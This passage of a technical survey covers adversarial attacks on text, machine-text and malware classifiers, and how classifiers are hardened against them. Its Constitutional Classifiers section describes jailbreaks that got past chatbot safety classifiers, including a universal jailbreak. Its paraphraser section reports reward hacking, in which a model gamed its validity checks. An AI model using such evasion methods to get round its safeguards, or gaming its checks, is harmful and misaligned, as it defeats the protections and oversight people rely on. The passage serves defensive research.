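Ranking the words by their influence on the classifier takes about one query per word and needs only the classifier's scores. The search then collects possible replacements for the most influential word from a thesaurus, or from a language model that fills the gap. It discards any that are the wrong part of speech, make the sentence ungrammatical, or change its meaning too much, as measured by a separate model that scores sentence similarity. It keeps the replacement that most lowers the classifier's score for the original label, then repeats the process with the next word until the label changes or no words are left.

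In one of Meng and Wattenhofer's examples, a classifier gave a critical review of a dinosaur film an 84.2% probability of being negative. Changing "boredom" to "ennui" lowered this to 76.6%, then changing "save" to "preserve" lowered it to 62.6%, and changing "unfortunately" to "regrettably" lowered it to 42.9%, so the classifier labelled the review positive. Their white-box attack succeeded on 96% to 99% of film reviews while replacing about 3% of the words. On short news items, it succeeded on about 87% and replaced around 15% of the words.

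*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin et al., 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which misspells the words that most influence a classifier's prediction so that the classifier no longer recognises them. Training a classifier on 20,000 of these samples together with the originals raised its accuracy on attacked samples from about 12% to 62%, but slightly lowered its accuracy on clean text.

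That result was encouraging in 2018, but a spellchecker did about as well. Running text through the spellchecker before a news classifier restored accuracy on one-letter errors to between 62% and 82% without retraining, but only to 34% when the attack deleted two letters from each chosen word. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar result for invisible characters and look-alike letters from other alphabets. Cleaning the text first returned detectors of machine-written text to roughly their normal performance, but it could not counter synonyms.

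Morris and colleagues also tested adversarial training against whole-word changes. Their classifier was a small network trained on 3,000 film-review sentences. The table shows its percentage accuracy on clean text and under five attacks.

| Trained against | Clean text | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | Pruthi | HotFlip | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.3 | 23.5 | 2.2 | 59.0 | 64.6 | 25.5 |
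| DeepWordBug, 20 passes | 76.4 | 35.1 | 4.8 | 57.1 | 65.1 | 27.6 |
| DeepWordBug, 75 passes | 73.2 | 44.7 | 13.4 | 58.3 | 66.9 | 32.8 |
| TextFooler, 20 passes | 61.9 | 40.1 | 29.6 | 52.6 | 55.8 | 39.4 |

Training against TextFooler's synonyms helped against TextFooler, DeepWordBug and BAE. It also made the classifier worse overall, which is why it seems to have hurt against the other two attacks. Before the training, the Pruthi attack, which introduces typing errors, fooled the classifier on 24% of the sentences it had labelled correctly. Afterwards, the figure was 15%.

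The loss of 15 points on clean text is harder to justify. It likely occurred because Morris and colleagues replaced the clean training sentences with attacked ones, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the two. Dyrmishi and colleagues, who used larger datasets and a stronger classifier, also found that training on TextFooler's samples gave only partial protection.

### Paraphrasers that learn to fool a classifier

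Word replacement can't reorder a sentence or change its style. A language model can do both. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, started with a model that already paraphrased well and used reinforcement learning to make its paraphrases adversarial. The reward for turning $x$ into $x'$ is

$$r(x, x') = \max\big(0,\ \min(\alpha,\ \eta\,\delta(x,x')\,[f(x)_y - f(x')_y])\big)$$

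The term in square brackets is the fall in the classifier's confidence in the true label. The factor $\delta$ is 1 if the paraphrase passes every validity check and 0 otherwise, while $\eta$ scales the reward and $\alpha$ caps it. If confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.30, the reward is $0.65\eta$, up to the cap, for a valid paraphrase and 0 for an invalid one. A separate penalty grows as the model's word choices diverge from the original paraphraser's, which helps keep the output readable.

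Three of the checks use other models. One rejects a paraphrase with at least a 20% probability of contradicting the original, another requires a similarity of at least 0.8, and the third tests whether the sentence is acceptable English. During development, the paraphraser learned to pass these checks without paraphrasing properly, which is known as *reward hacking*. It cut sentences to a couple of words or softened them by adding "nonetheless" at the end, so Roth and colleagues added checks on length and contrast words. They also recorded it appending telephone numbers, padding a sentence with "and and and", and dropping "fails to" from a bad review.

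In the best runs, at least one of 48 paraphrases fooled the classifier for 85.5% of film reviews and 88.1% of financial news items, compared with 14.5% and 11.3% before the reinforcement learning. The most successful word-replacement search did slightly better, but it needed about 1,000 queries per text, while the paraphraser used 48, not counting its training queries.

The samples were much less useful as training data than these rates suggest. People who read a small selection of the financial news samples judged that only 59% had kept their original label, compared with 50% for the strongest word-replacement search. All of these samples had passed the automatic checks.

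### When the validity check fails

A generator can also write text from scratch. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, trained a network that takes random numbers and a chosen label, such as "positive", and writes a film review to match. One part of its loss falls when the classifier gets the review wrong. Another part comes from discriminators like those in a GAN, one for each label, which are the only check that a review matches its label.

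When Ren and colleagues removed them, the attack success rate on short film reviews rose slightly, from 90.2% to 94.1%, but the share of samples that people agreed had the intended label dropped from 75% to 15%. The generator had learned to put the word "bad" in a "positive" review, which was the easiest way to get it classified as negative.

Generated samples whose meaning has flipped give a defender training examples with the wrong labels. Out of 1,000 generated "positive" reviews, about 250 would be mislabelled with the discriminators and about 850 without them. A classifier trained on the second batch learns that "bad" is a sign of a good review. The attack success rate does not reveal this problem, since samples whose meaning has flipped count as successes.

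The usual test after retraining doesn't reveal label errors either. Ren and colleagues retrained their classifier on generated reviews, and its accuracy on other generated reviews rose from 0% to over 90%, with no loss on real ones. But the test reviews came from the same generator and had the same kind of label errors. If only 75% were labelled correctly, a classifier that agreed with every human reader would have scored 75%, so some of the improvement must have come from learning the generator's mistakes.

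The simplest protection against wrong labels is to have people read a random sample of the generated texts before training, without seeing the intended labels. The sample should come from the texts that fooled the classifier, because reversing a text's meaning is one way to fool it, so errors will be concentrated there.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text largely avoid this problem because their labels depend on whether a human or a machine wrote the text. A machine's paraphrase is still machine-written even if the meaning changes.

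Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, trained a detector and a paraphraser against each other. They took 160,000 human-written web documents and had a language model continue the opening words of each, which gave every human text a machine-written counterpart. In each round, the paraphraser rewrites some of the machine texts. Its reward is the detector's estimate of the probability that the rewrite is human. The detector then trains on human texts $x_h$, machine texts $x_m$ and paraphrases $x_p$:

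$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}\log D(x_h) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\log\big(1 - D(x_m)\big) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\log\big(1 - D(x_p)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the estimated probability that a text is human. Each human text comes with two machine texts, so Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 to balance the human and machine texts. The rounds continue until the detector stops improving on separate validation texts.

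They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. Random guessing scores 0.5. When GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was not used in training, paraphrased the machine texts, RADAR scored 0.857 and the next best detector scored 0.651. Without paraphrasing, RADAR scored 0.856 and the best detector scored 0.904.

Shill and Nandi retested RADAR three years later and got weaker results. Its AUROC was still good, at 0.874, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, it caught only 24% of machine texts. After DIPPER, a standard tool, paraphrased the machine texts, RADAR caught 21%. Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models and has had no adversarial training, fell from 74% to 68%. RADAR's drop was smaller, but it caught far fewer texts even before paraphrasing. AUROC averages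 over all thresholds, so it can be high even when a detector is nearly useless at the strict threshold that an accusation of cheating calls for. At the same 1% threshold, RADAR flagged 61% of human texts that had been cut to 50 words.

Shill and Nandi also altered the human texts, which earlier tests had mostly left unchanged. Honest writers put their own work through translation and grammar tools, so detectors of machine text cannot rely on the assumption Dalvi and colleagues could make about email, that nobody disguises a legitimate message. On one dataset, translating the machine texts into another language and back raised RADAR's AUROC from 0.921 to 0.956. When the human texts were translated the same way, the AUROC fell to 0.554, and RADAR flagged 37% of the human texts as machine-written. Defenders of these detectors therefore need a perturbation set for human texts too.

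### RADAR's successors

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents GREATER, which trains its detector against word replacement instead of paraphrasing. The generator uses a surrogate model to rank words, then replaces them until the text fools the detector. It then tries restoring each original word in turn, keeping the restoration if the text still fools the detector. The generator and detector update in the same training step, so the samples get harder as the detector improves. The table shows attack success rates against RADAR, GREATER and an undefended detector.

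| Attack | Undefended | RADAR | GREATER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 70.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Typing errors introduced during writing | 60.1 | 41.5 | 1.1 |
| TextFooler | 72.3 | 14.5 | 6.1 |
| GREATER's own generator | 96.6 | 71.0 | 46.1 |
| Average of all 17 attacks | 45.2 | 18.6 | 5.5 |

RADAR is slightly better than GREATER against paraphrasing, the attack it trained on, but much worse against typing errors. GREATER protects against a broader range of attacks, which succeed 5.5% of the time on average, but its own generator, the strongest attack in the test, still succeeded nearly half the time. These rates cover only machine-written texts, so they don't measure how often either detector flags human writing as machine-written.

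*Fight Poison with Poison* (Duan, Zhou and Li, 2026) presents REACT, a method for defenders with very little labelled data. A language model rewrites each text after seeing two examples from a pool, the ones that a surrogate detector rates as most human and most machine-like. Each rewrite joins the pool, which gives the language model better examples to imitate later. Rewrites of human texts also go into training, labelled as machine-written. That label is a policy decision, and it would train the detector to flag an essay that a student wrote and then asked a chatbot to polish.

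Across four datasets and four kinds of attack, attacks on REACT succeeded 10.0% of the time on average, 3.7 points less than attacks on the best competing detector in each setting. In one test with 64 training examples, RADAR and GREATER both fell close to chance when a language model rewrote the texts to sound more human. Duan and colleagues had retrained both systems from scratch on those 64 examples, so the result shows how they perform with scarce data but is little evidence about the versions their developers trained.

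Attackers can also train paraphrasers to evade detection. *StealthRL* (2026) describes one trained with reinforcement learning against several detectors at once. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the tested detectors caught an average of only 2.4% of its texts, and it also evaded two detectors it had not been trained against. By contrast, most of Shill and Nandi's detectors kept much of their original detection rate against DIPPER, a paraphraser not designed for evasion. A detector that withstands an ordinary paraphraser may therefore still fail against one trained to evade it. The obvious response is to train the detector against such a paraphraser, but *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) points out that training loops of this kind need a lot of computing and are hard to scale.

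### Constitutional Classifiers

Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to stop them from giving dangerous help, for example with chemical weapons. Attackers try to get past these safeguards with *jailbreaks*, which are ways of wording requests to evade them. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the reply as the model writes it.

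Their training data came from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A language model wrote prompts and replies for each kind, and each text was labelled according to the rule used to write it. To get more samples, the researchers had models translate these texts, reword them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. This is closer to adversarial retraining than to RADAR's loop, since most of the samples were not designed to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses. The list of harmless topics matters as much as the list of harmful ones, because examples based on it train the classifier to allow ordinary chemistry questions.

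In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against an unguarded Claude model and 4.4% against the guarded one. Refusals of real users' traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computing. Invited testers had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all forbidden questions, but that prototype refused far too many harmless requests. In a week-long public challenge that Anthropic ran on the improved system in February 2025, four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

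*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) introduced a classifier that judges each reply together with the question, because a reply can look innocent on its own. A lightweight classifier, which reuses the chatbot's internal calculations, screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Anthropic reports a fortyfold saving in computing over running the large classifier on every exchange, and a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. These gains came mostly from the system's design, though adversarial data also contributed.

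### Model size and computing power

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) examines whether larger language-model classifiers are safer from attack. It covers models from under 10 million to about 12 billion parameters, on tasks such as spam filtering and classifying film reviews. The main attacks add a short string of meaningless text to the input. The original wording stays intact, so the correct label still applies and there is no need to check whether the meaning has changed.

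Without adversarial training, larger classifiers were sometimes more robust than smaller ones and sometimes less. With it, larger models needed fewer adversarial samples to reach a given level of robustness, but each sample took so much more computation to process that smaller models reached that level with less computation overall. Defenders therefore have a reason to choose a large model if they are short of good samples, but not if they are short of computing power.

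Attackers also benefit from more computing power. When Howe and colleagues ran an attack for longer, its success rate rose smoothly, even against hardened classifiers. At every model size they tested, an attacker could offset a doubling of the computing power spent on the defender's training by less than doubling the computing power spent on the attack. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and they suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage, but the trend would have to continue well beyond the largest model they trained.

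## Setting up and running the training loop

The training loop controls which of a generator's samples the classifier learns from, in what proportion and for how long. The version below runs in rounds and works with any of the generators described so far. "Malicious" refers to whichever class an adversary produces.

```
 1  train the classifier f on the clean data D
 2  start an empty collection A
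 3  for each round, up to a maximum:
 4      train or restart the generator against the current f
 5      for each malicious input x in D:
 6          search the perturbation set of x for versions that fool f
 7          discard versions that fail the validity checks
 8          give the remaining versions the label of x
 9      remove duplicates and add the rest to A
10      train f on D mixed with samples from A, in a chosen proportion
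11      attack f on separate validation data with a new generator
12      record the attack success rate and the clean performance
13      stop if neither has improved for several rounds
14  return the version of f with the best balance of the two
```

In its simplest form, the loop runs for a single round. Lobascio, Andresini and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training to Improve Accuracy and Robustness*, trained a network on 2,381 features of Windows programs, then used FGSM to alter the features of the malicious ones by up to 0.025 each. They trained the final network on both the original and altered samples. Stopping after one round is risky, because the classifier may still miss new adversarial samples. Hu and Tan's forest caught all of the old samples and none of the new ones.

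If the generator is fast enough to run for every batch, lines 4 to 8 apply only to the malicious inputs in the current batch. Line 10 becomes a single update on that batch, and the loop then discards the samples.

### A worked example

Suppose a linear classifier takes five yes-or-no features. An attacker cannot remove the first two, which have weights of 3 and 2, but can add any of the other three, which have weights of −2, −2 and −1. The classifier adds a constant bias of −1 to every score, and a positive score means malicious.

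The classifier learns by the perceptron rule with a step size of 1. When it misses a malicious sample, it adds 1 to the bias and to the weight of every feature the sample has. When it flags a benign sample, it subtracts 1 from the bias and from the weight of every feature that sample has.

A malicious program with both fixed features scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. Adding the first two addable features lowers the score to 0, so the program evades detection. One update on that altered program changes the weights to 4, 3, −1, −1 and −1, and the bias to 0. The program now scores 4 even with all three additions, so no version of it evades detection.

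Benign program A, which has the second fixed feature and the first addable one, now causes a false alarm with a score of 2. A defender who looked only at attacks would miss it and stop training here. One update on A lowers its score to −1, and the malware still scores 1 with all three additions.

Benign program B has the first fixed feature and the first addable one, and it still scores 1. Correcting that mistake lets the malware evade detection again, and more easily than at the start, because adding only the first addable feature is now enough. The generator therefore has to run again, and it returns the lowest-scoring version, which has all three additions. One update on that version and another on B fix both problems.

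| Update | Weights | Bias | Malware, lowest-scoring version | Benign A | Benign B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, −2, −2, −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Malware with two additions | 4, 3, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Benign A | 4, 2, −2, −1, −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Benign B | 3, 2, −3, −1, −1 | −2 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| Malware with three additions | 4, 3, −2, 0, 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Benign B | 3, 3, −3, 0, 0 | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

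The final classifier detects all eight versions of the malware and labels both benign programs as benign. It does not use two of the features the attacker can add, and it relies more evenly on the two the attacker cannot remove.

The updates stopped because some set of weights labels all these programs correctly, and when such a set exists, the perceptron rule always finds one after a finite number of corrections. If a benign program had the same features as an altered version of the malware, as could happen with MalGAN's changes, no weights could label both correctly and the updates would never stop.

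### Which samples to train on

Samples generated for each batch always target the current classifier, but if they are then discarded, later updates can undo what the classifier learned from them. Bostani and colleagues suggest that linear classifiers are especially prone to this because they are too inflexible to fit a new adversarial sample without disturbing earlier adjustments. The update on benign program B is a small example. A loop that works in rounds can keep its old samples. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues did this, as did McFadden and colleagues.

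Generator speed usually determines whether a defender generates samples during training or beforehand, but a defender with both a fast and a slow generator could run the fast one throughout training and mix in stored samples from the slow one.

Another choice is whether to keep altered inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. The min-max objective uses the version of each input with the highest loss, whether or not it crosses the threshold. With the usual logarithmic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-s})$ for a malicious sample with score $s$, the malware in the example starts with a loss of 0.018. Adding one feature of weight −2 lowers its score from 4 to 2. The classifier still detects it, but the loss rises to 0.127, seven times as much. Training on this failed attack would therefore still change the weights, whereas the perceptron rule would leave them unchanged because it updates them only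 when a sample is misclassified.

Jin and Apostolaki kept failed attacks for this reason, while McFadden and colleagues kept only successful ones. Keeping every failure would fill the collection with samples the classifier already handles easily, so a sensible compromise is to keep the failures that came closest to succeeding.

A successful attack can also supply more than one sample. Many generators stop as soon as a program evades the classifier. In its tests of existing generators, *Phantomware* let them continue for a fixed number of iterations and collected every evasive version they found.

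### Labels and duplicates

The malicious label on an altered malware sample is correct only if the sample is still malware. *Phantomware* argues that defenders can skip running altered programs to check that they still work, since the samples serve only as training data. Skipping this check saves a great deal of effort, but a defender should still run a random selection of the altered programs to estimate how often the edits break them. For text, people have to read a selection instead.

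It also helps to compare each new sample with the benign training data. A few exact matches may come from a badly specified edit, but many suggest that the features cannot separate the classes under the assumed attack, in which case further rounds will not help.

McFadden and colleagues add only unique samples to the training set. Otherwise, a variant that the generator finds a hundred times would count a hundred times in the loss, regardless of how informative it is. The check for duplicates should compare features rather than files, because two different programs with the same features give the classifier identical inputs.

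Removing exact duplicates still leaves near-duplicates. In one *Phantomware* test, a detector initially recognised one of ten recent files from the Vflooder malware family. After training on five altered files from one generator, it recognised all ten, but after training on 49 from another generator, it recognised only four. Training on the combined samples of the less helpful generators, 55 files in total, also resulted in only four detections. The exact numbers mean little because the test covered one family and ten files, but the 49 samples did lie close together in the detector's internal representation.

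### The share of adversarial samples

Bostani and colleagues varied the share of malicious training samples that the generator altered from 10% to 100%. Neural networks usually became more robust as the share rose, with little loss of clean performance. Linear classifiers also became more robust, but their clean performance fell markedly. The researchers recommend starting with a small share and raising it while watching both robustness and clean performance.

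When training runs in rounds, the share of adversarial samples can grow without anyone choosing it. One REPLICANT experiment collected about 52,000 distinct adversarial samples over 15 rounds. Its source dataset has about 22,500 malicious apps covering four years, and each detector trained on only part of one year. Adversarial samples can soon outnumber the malware they came from unless the defender limits how many go into each batch or gives them less weight.

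Li and colleagues found that when classes were uneven in size, oversampling the smaller ones by repeating their examples improved the results of adversarial training, measured by a score that counted every class equally. Their test came from a malware classification challenge that the MIT Lincoln Laboratory organised in 2019.

### When to stop

AutoRobust and REPLICANT both ran the training loop for 15 rounds. A fixed number of rounds is easy to plan for, but the right number depends on the classifier and the generator. In AutoRobust, the attack success rate fell within the first few rounds, so a defender could have stopped earlier if the validation results had levelled off.

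Lobascio and colleagues allowed up to 150 passes through the data and stopped early if the validation loss did not improve. That loss reflects robustness only if the validation data include attacked samples that the generator produces afresh for the current classifier. Li and colleagues found that their networks tended to overfit the adversarial samples, though not the original ones. The loss on stored adversarial samples can therefore keep falling after resistance to new ones has stopped improving.

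Before starting, the defender should also limit how much clean performance can be lost, for example by setting a maximum drop in the detection rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Without a limit, the defender could easily accept one small loss after another. Line 14 of the loop returns the best recorded version because the last one may have gained a little robustness in exchange for a large loss of clean performance.

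A fair comparison between a hardened classifier and the original has to account for the hardened one's extra training. AutoRobust's malware detector was slightly more accurate on clean data after hardening than before. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that it had trained for 15 more passes than the original, though they think adversarial samples may also help prevent overfitting. Training the original for the same number of extra passes on clean data would separate the two effects.

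### Which features and models gain most

The best settings depend on the classifier's input features and how flexible the classifier is. Bostani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors to study this. In the November 2025 revision of their paper, they compare a sparse set of 10,000 features, few of which appear in any one app, with a dense set of 379, and test each set with a neural network, a linear classifier and a decision tree.

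The table covers two of their generators: PGD, which changes features freely, and EvadeDroid, which produces realisable samples. "Gain" is the increase in robust accuracy, in percentage points, over the same model without hardening. The attackers could change as many features as the training generator could.

| Features | Model | Trained on | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid | Clean F1, before → after |
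|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Network | PGD | 26.4 | 29.6 | 88.9 → 88.9 |
| Sparse | Network | EvadeDroid | 0.0 | 17.7 | 88.9 → 90.4 |
| Sparse | Linear | PGD | 47.3 | 52.6 | 86.1 → 76.2 |
| Sparse | Linear | EvadeDroid | 0.5 | 6.5 | 86.1 → 85.5 |
| Sparse | Tree | PGD | 19.0 | 6.2 | 81.4 → 78.9 |
| Sparse | Tree | EvadeDroid | 2.3 | 6.2 | 81.4 → 83.6 |
| Dense | Network | PGD | 47.4 | 59.4 | 82.8 → 81.7 |
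| Dense | Network | EvadeDroid | 86.0 | 84.8 | 82.8 → 82.3 |
| Dense | Linear | PGD | 65.4 | 76.7 | 71.3 → 51.0 |
| Dense | Linear | EvadeDroid | 31.7 | 23.3 | 71.3 → 71.2 |
| Dense | Tree | PGD | 62.1 | 52.9 | 79.5 → 70.7 |
| Dense | Tree | EvadeDroid | 62.2 | 41.7 | 79.5 → 78.6 |

Some of these figures are lower than in the 2024 version, which included attacks that the unhardened model already withstood. For example, the dense network's robust accuracy of 94.3% against PK-Greedy corresponds to a gain of 86.0 points.

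Every gain was larger with the dense features. Bostani and colleagues explain that a generator can explore more of a small feature space, so fewer weak regions go unnoticed. They recommend dense features, but before any hardening, these features lowered the clean F1 score of all three models, by 6 points for the network and 15 for the linear classifier.

Training on realisable samples preserved clean performance in almost every case, but it gave substantial robustness only with the dense features. On the sparse features, training on EvadeDroid's samples gave the network no protection against PK-Greedy and little against EvadeDroid itself. With 10,000 features, these samples probably covered too few of the changes either attack could make.

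On the dense features, training the linear classifiers on PGD samples added 65 to 77 points of robust accuracy but cut the clean F1 score by 20 points, so part of the gain may come from the classifiers flagging more apps.

Bostani and colleagues varied the maximum number of features the generator could alter from 5 to 100. For networks, robustness showed no consistent trend and clean performance barely changed. The linear classifier on sparse features became more robust as PGD was allowed to alter more features, but its clean F1 score fell to 72.6 at 100. Raising the limit to as many as 800 on the sparse features brought little or no benefit and made the linear classifier worse.

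Training on stronger samples did not always give more robustness. PGD pushes samples further past the threshold than JSMA, another generator that changes features freely. But in half of 240 comparisons on one of the two datasets, training on JSMA's samples gave more robustness than training on PGD's. JSMA often worked better for the networks, while linear classifiers on sparse features needed PGD. With 100 changes allowed, training on JSMA's samples raised a linear classifier's robust accuracy against PK-Greedy by 0.4 points, compared with 46.1 points for PGD's.

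Bostani and colleagues conclude that defenders should prefer deep networks and should harden linear models only with samples that have small changes or barely cross the threshold. They suggest realisable samples for networks with dense features, and freely changed samples for networks and trees with sparse features. Their advice on linear models may be too pessimistic, since REPLICANT's realisable samples made a linear classifier with 10,000 features resistant to both attackers in REPLICANT's test, though the classifier performed somewhat worse on clean data. REPLICANT's samples were probably far more varied than those from PK-Greedy or EvadeDroid.

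Hardened models often did better on the second dataset, where malicious and benign apps form more distinct groups. When the groups overlap, the decision boundary can't move as far around the malware without flagging benign apps.

### Hardening decision trees

A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of tests, called splits, such as whether a file is larger than a given size. An ordinary tree has no weights to adjust gradually, so adding new adversarial samples usually requires rebuilding it from scratch.

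One approach is to do that in every round. According to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph began this line of work in 2016. They expressed the search for an adversarial sample as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some quantities must be whole numbers. They used a standard solver to find samples that fooled the whole group of trees, then trained a more robust group on those samples. Retraining in rounds can work well for random forests, as it did with REPLICANT's samples.

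The alternative is to account for the attacker when choosing each split, which removes the need for a separate generator. Ordinary training picks the split that leaves the two resulting groups as pure as possible. A common measure is Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the malicious share of a group. It is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mixture. Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, score each split by its impurity after the attacker has made the most damaging moves:

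$$\text{score} = \max_{\text{allowed moves}} \left[\frac{n_1}{n}\,2p_1(1-p_1) + \frac{n_2}{n}\,2p_2(1-p_2)\right]$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of samples in the two groups, $n$ is their total, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the fractions of each group that are malicious. The best split has the lowest score.

Suppose there are ten malicious and ten benign programs. Splitting on the amount of unused space in the file separates them perfectly, for an impurity of 0. Splitting on a function that the malware needs puts nine malicious programs and one benign one in one group, and one malicious program and nine benign ones in the other, for an impurity of 0.18. Ordinary training would choose the split on unused space. But an attacker can change the amount of unused space and move all ten malicious programs into the benign group, which raises that split's impurity to 0.5. The attacker can't change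 the needed function, so the impurity of the second split stays at 0.18 and the robust rule chooses it.

Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who can shift every feature by up to the same amount, which fits few real attackers. Calzavara and colleagues' TREANT (2020) lets the defender write rules for what the attacker can do to each feature, but it is slow because it runs an iterative solver for every split. GROOT, which Vos and Verwer introduced in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), calculates the worst-case impurity directly and builds trees about a hundred times faster than the best earlier method. With GROOT, the defender sets limits for each feature and a parameter that trades accuracy on ordinary inputs against robustness.

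Separate limits for each feature can express an add-only rule, but not a rule that links features, such as the byte-count rule for network traffic. Training a tree with these limits therefore guards against some changes that no attacker can make. For tightly linked features, retraining on samples from a generator that enforces the rules is probably better.

Bostani and colleagues tested a different kind of tree, whose splits are gradual rather than all-or-nothing, so it has gradients and can train like a network. Its results were unstable. With the dense features and PGD, its robust accuracy against PK-Greedy was 58.1% with 50 allowed changes, 18.8% with 55 and 49.2% with 60. A defender who tried only one of these settings could have misjudged the tree's robustness.

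### When samples become scarce

As a classifier hardens, the generator finds fewer samples that fool it. The easiest evasions disappear first, and the remaining ones may require a longer or more unusual combination of changes. A trained generator also has less to learn from, because fewer of its attempts change the score. If the loop removes duplicates, the number of new samples falls even faster, because the generator keeps repeating earlier ones.

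For REPLICANT, McFadden and colleagues compared a fixed amount of policy training per round with a schedule that doubled that amount every five rounds. The table shows how many distinct adversarial samples each schedule produced in selected rounds.

| Policy training | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 10 | Round 11 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 15,776 | 1,930 | 865 | 134 | 88 | 82 |
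| Doubled every five rounds | 16,209 | 1,717 | 1,998 | 541 | 3,444 | 221 |

With fixed training, the number of evasive samples fell sharply after the fifth round, even though the detectors still had weaknesses. The longer schedule used three times as much policy training and produced about 12,300 samples in rounds 6 to 15, compared with 2,100 under fixed training. A defender who saw only the fixed-training results might have wrongly concluded that the detectors were nearly immune.

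Doubling the training only delayed the shortage. With four times the original amount of training, the supply still fell from 3,444 samples to 221 within five rounds. The comparison did not measure how much robustness the extra samples added.

When the generator finds few new samples, the defender should first give it more time and then try a different one. If either step produces many new samples, the loop should continue. If neither does, the classifier may withstand the listed changes, or both generators may be missing the same weakness. Repeating the last few samples to fill the usual share of each batch is a poor substitute for finding new ones, because it encourages the overfitting that Li and colleagues observed.

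### When a generator finds nothing at all

*Phantomware*, published in October 2026, gives a formal version of its objection that a program may have no variant that evades the detector. Let $V(m)$ be the set of all working variants of a malicious program $m$, and let $D$ be a detector that outputs 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. The variants that evade it are

$$E(m, D) = \{m' \in V(m) : D(m') = 0\}$$

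In the worked example, the final classifier detects all eight versions of the malware, so there is no evasive version to find. Even when one exists, no fixed number of search steps is enough to find it for every program, detector and generator.

The objection matters most for defenders who have only a few examples of a new malware family and want altered copies to help the detector recognise future variants.

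*Phantomware* tests this situation with MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. For each of 57 malware families, MalConv was trained on five files from that family and all the available malware from the others, then tested on the family's ten most recent files. It missed 60 of the 570 test files, and those 60 came from 23 of the families.

The experiment then applied 11 existing generators to the five training files from each family, 285 files in total. Most generators found no evasive version of most files. One failed on 99% of them, while the most successful failed on 3.5%.

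These results support a weaker claim than the formal argument suggests. Together, the 11 generators found at least one evasive version for 98.3% of the files and for every family. They produced 4,336 samples in total, or about 15 per file; the paper's average of 1.4 per file is for each generator. More than half of the samples came from a single generator, so a defender using only one of the others would have had far fewer. Using several generators removes most of the risk of finding no evasive samples, but the samples may still be too similar to be useful.

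### Generating internal representations instead

Before its final decision, MalConv reduces each program to 128 numbers, called an *embedding*. *Phantomware* proposes creating new embeddings directly, instead of altering programs, and labeling them malicious.

It starts from the embeddings of 2,000 benign programs, called anchors. Half are the ones closest to the known malware from the target family, and half lie at the outer edges of the benign data. For each of the 128 numbers, the method then calculates the difference between the malware's average and the anchors' average. It gives more weight to numbers that differ a lot between the two groups and vary little within each. The weighted differences form a direction $v$ that points from benign programs towards the malware. Each new embedding is an anchor $g$ moved some way in that direction:

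$$\tilde{m} = g + \alpha v$$

The method picks $\alpha$ at random between 0.1 and 1. For example, if embeddings had only two dimensions, an anchor at (0.2, 0.5), a direction of (0.6, 0.1) and an $\alpha$ of 0.5 would give a new embedding at (0.5, 0.55). The calculation always produces a result, even if the defender has only one malicious file.

The last step retrains only MalConv's final layer, on real programs and 50 new embeddings per family, with the new embeddings given double weight. MalConv then detected 558 of the 570 recent files, up from 510. Using 500 embeddings instead of 50 gave about the same result, which again suggests that extra samples of the same kind add little.

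The retrained versions also raised more false alarms, flagging between 1% and 8% of benign files, while MalConv had flagged less than 1%. Lowering MalConv's threshold would also have caught more malware and raised more false alarms, so comparing detection counts at different false-positive rates overstates how much the new embeddings helped.

The increase is unsurprising, because the method places samples labelled malicious close to benign programs, whether or not real malware could produce those embeddings. But retraining on the 11 generators' altered programs had a similar effect. It matched *Phantomware*'s detection rate for 18 of the 23 difficult families, and it raised the false-positive rate above 10% for three families. Either method may be worth trying for a family with only a handful of known files, provided the defender resets the threshold afterwards and checks that detection is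 still better than before.

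## What the loop costs and how to reduce it

When a generator works on real programs, producing the samples usually takes far longer than training on them. A rough formula for the running time is

$$T = \frac{N \times s}{W} + T_{\text{train}}$$

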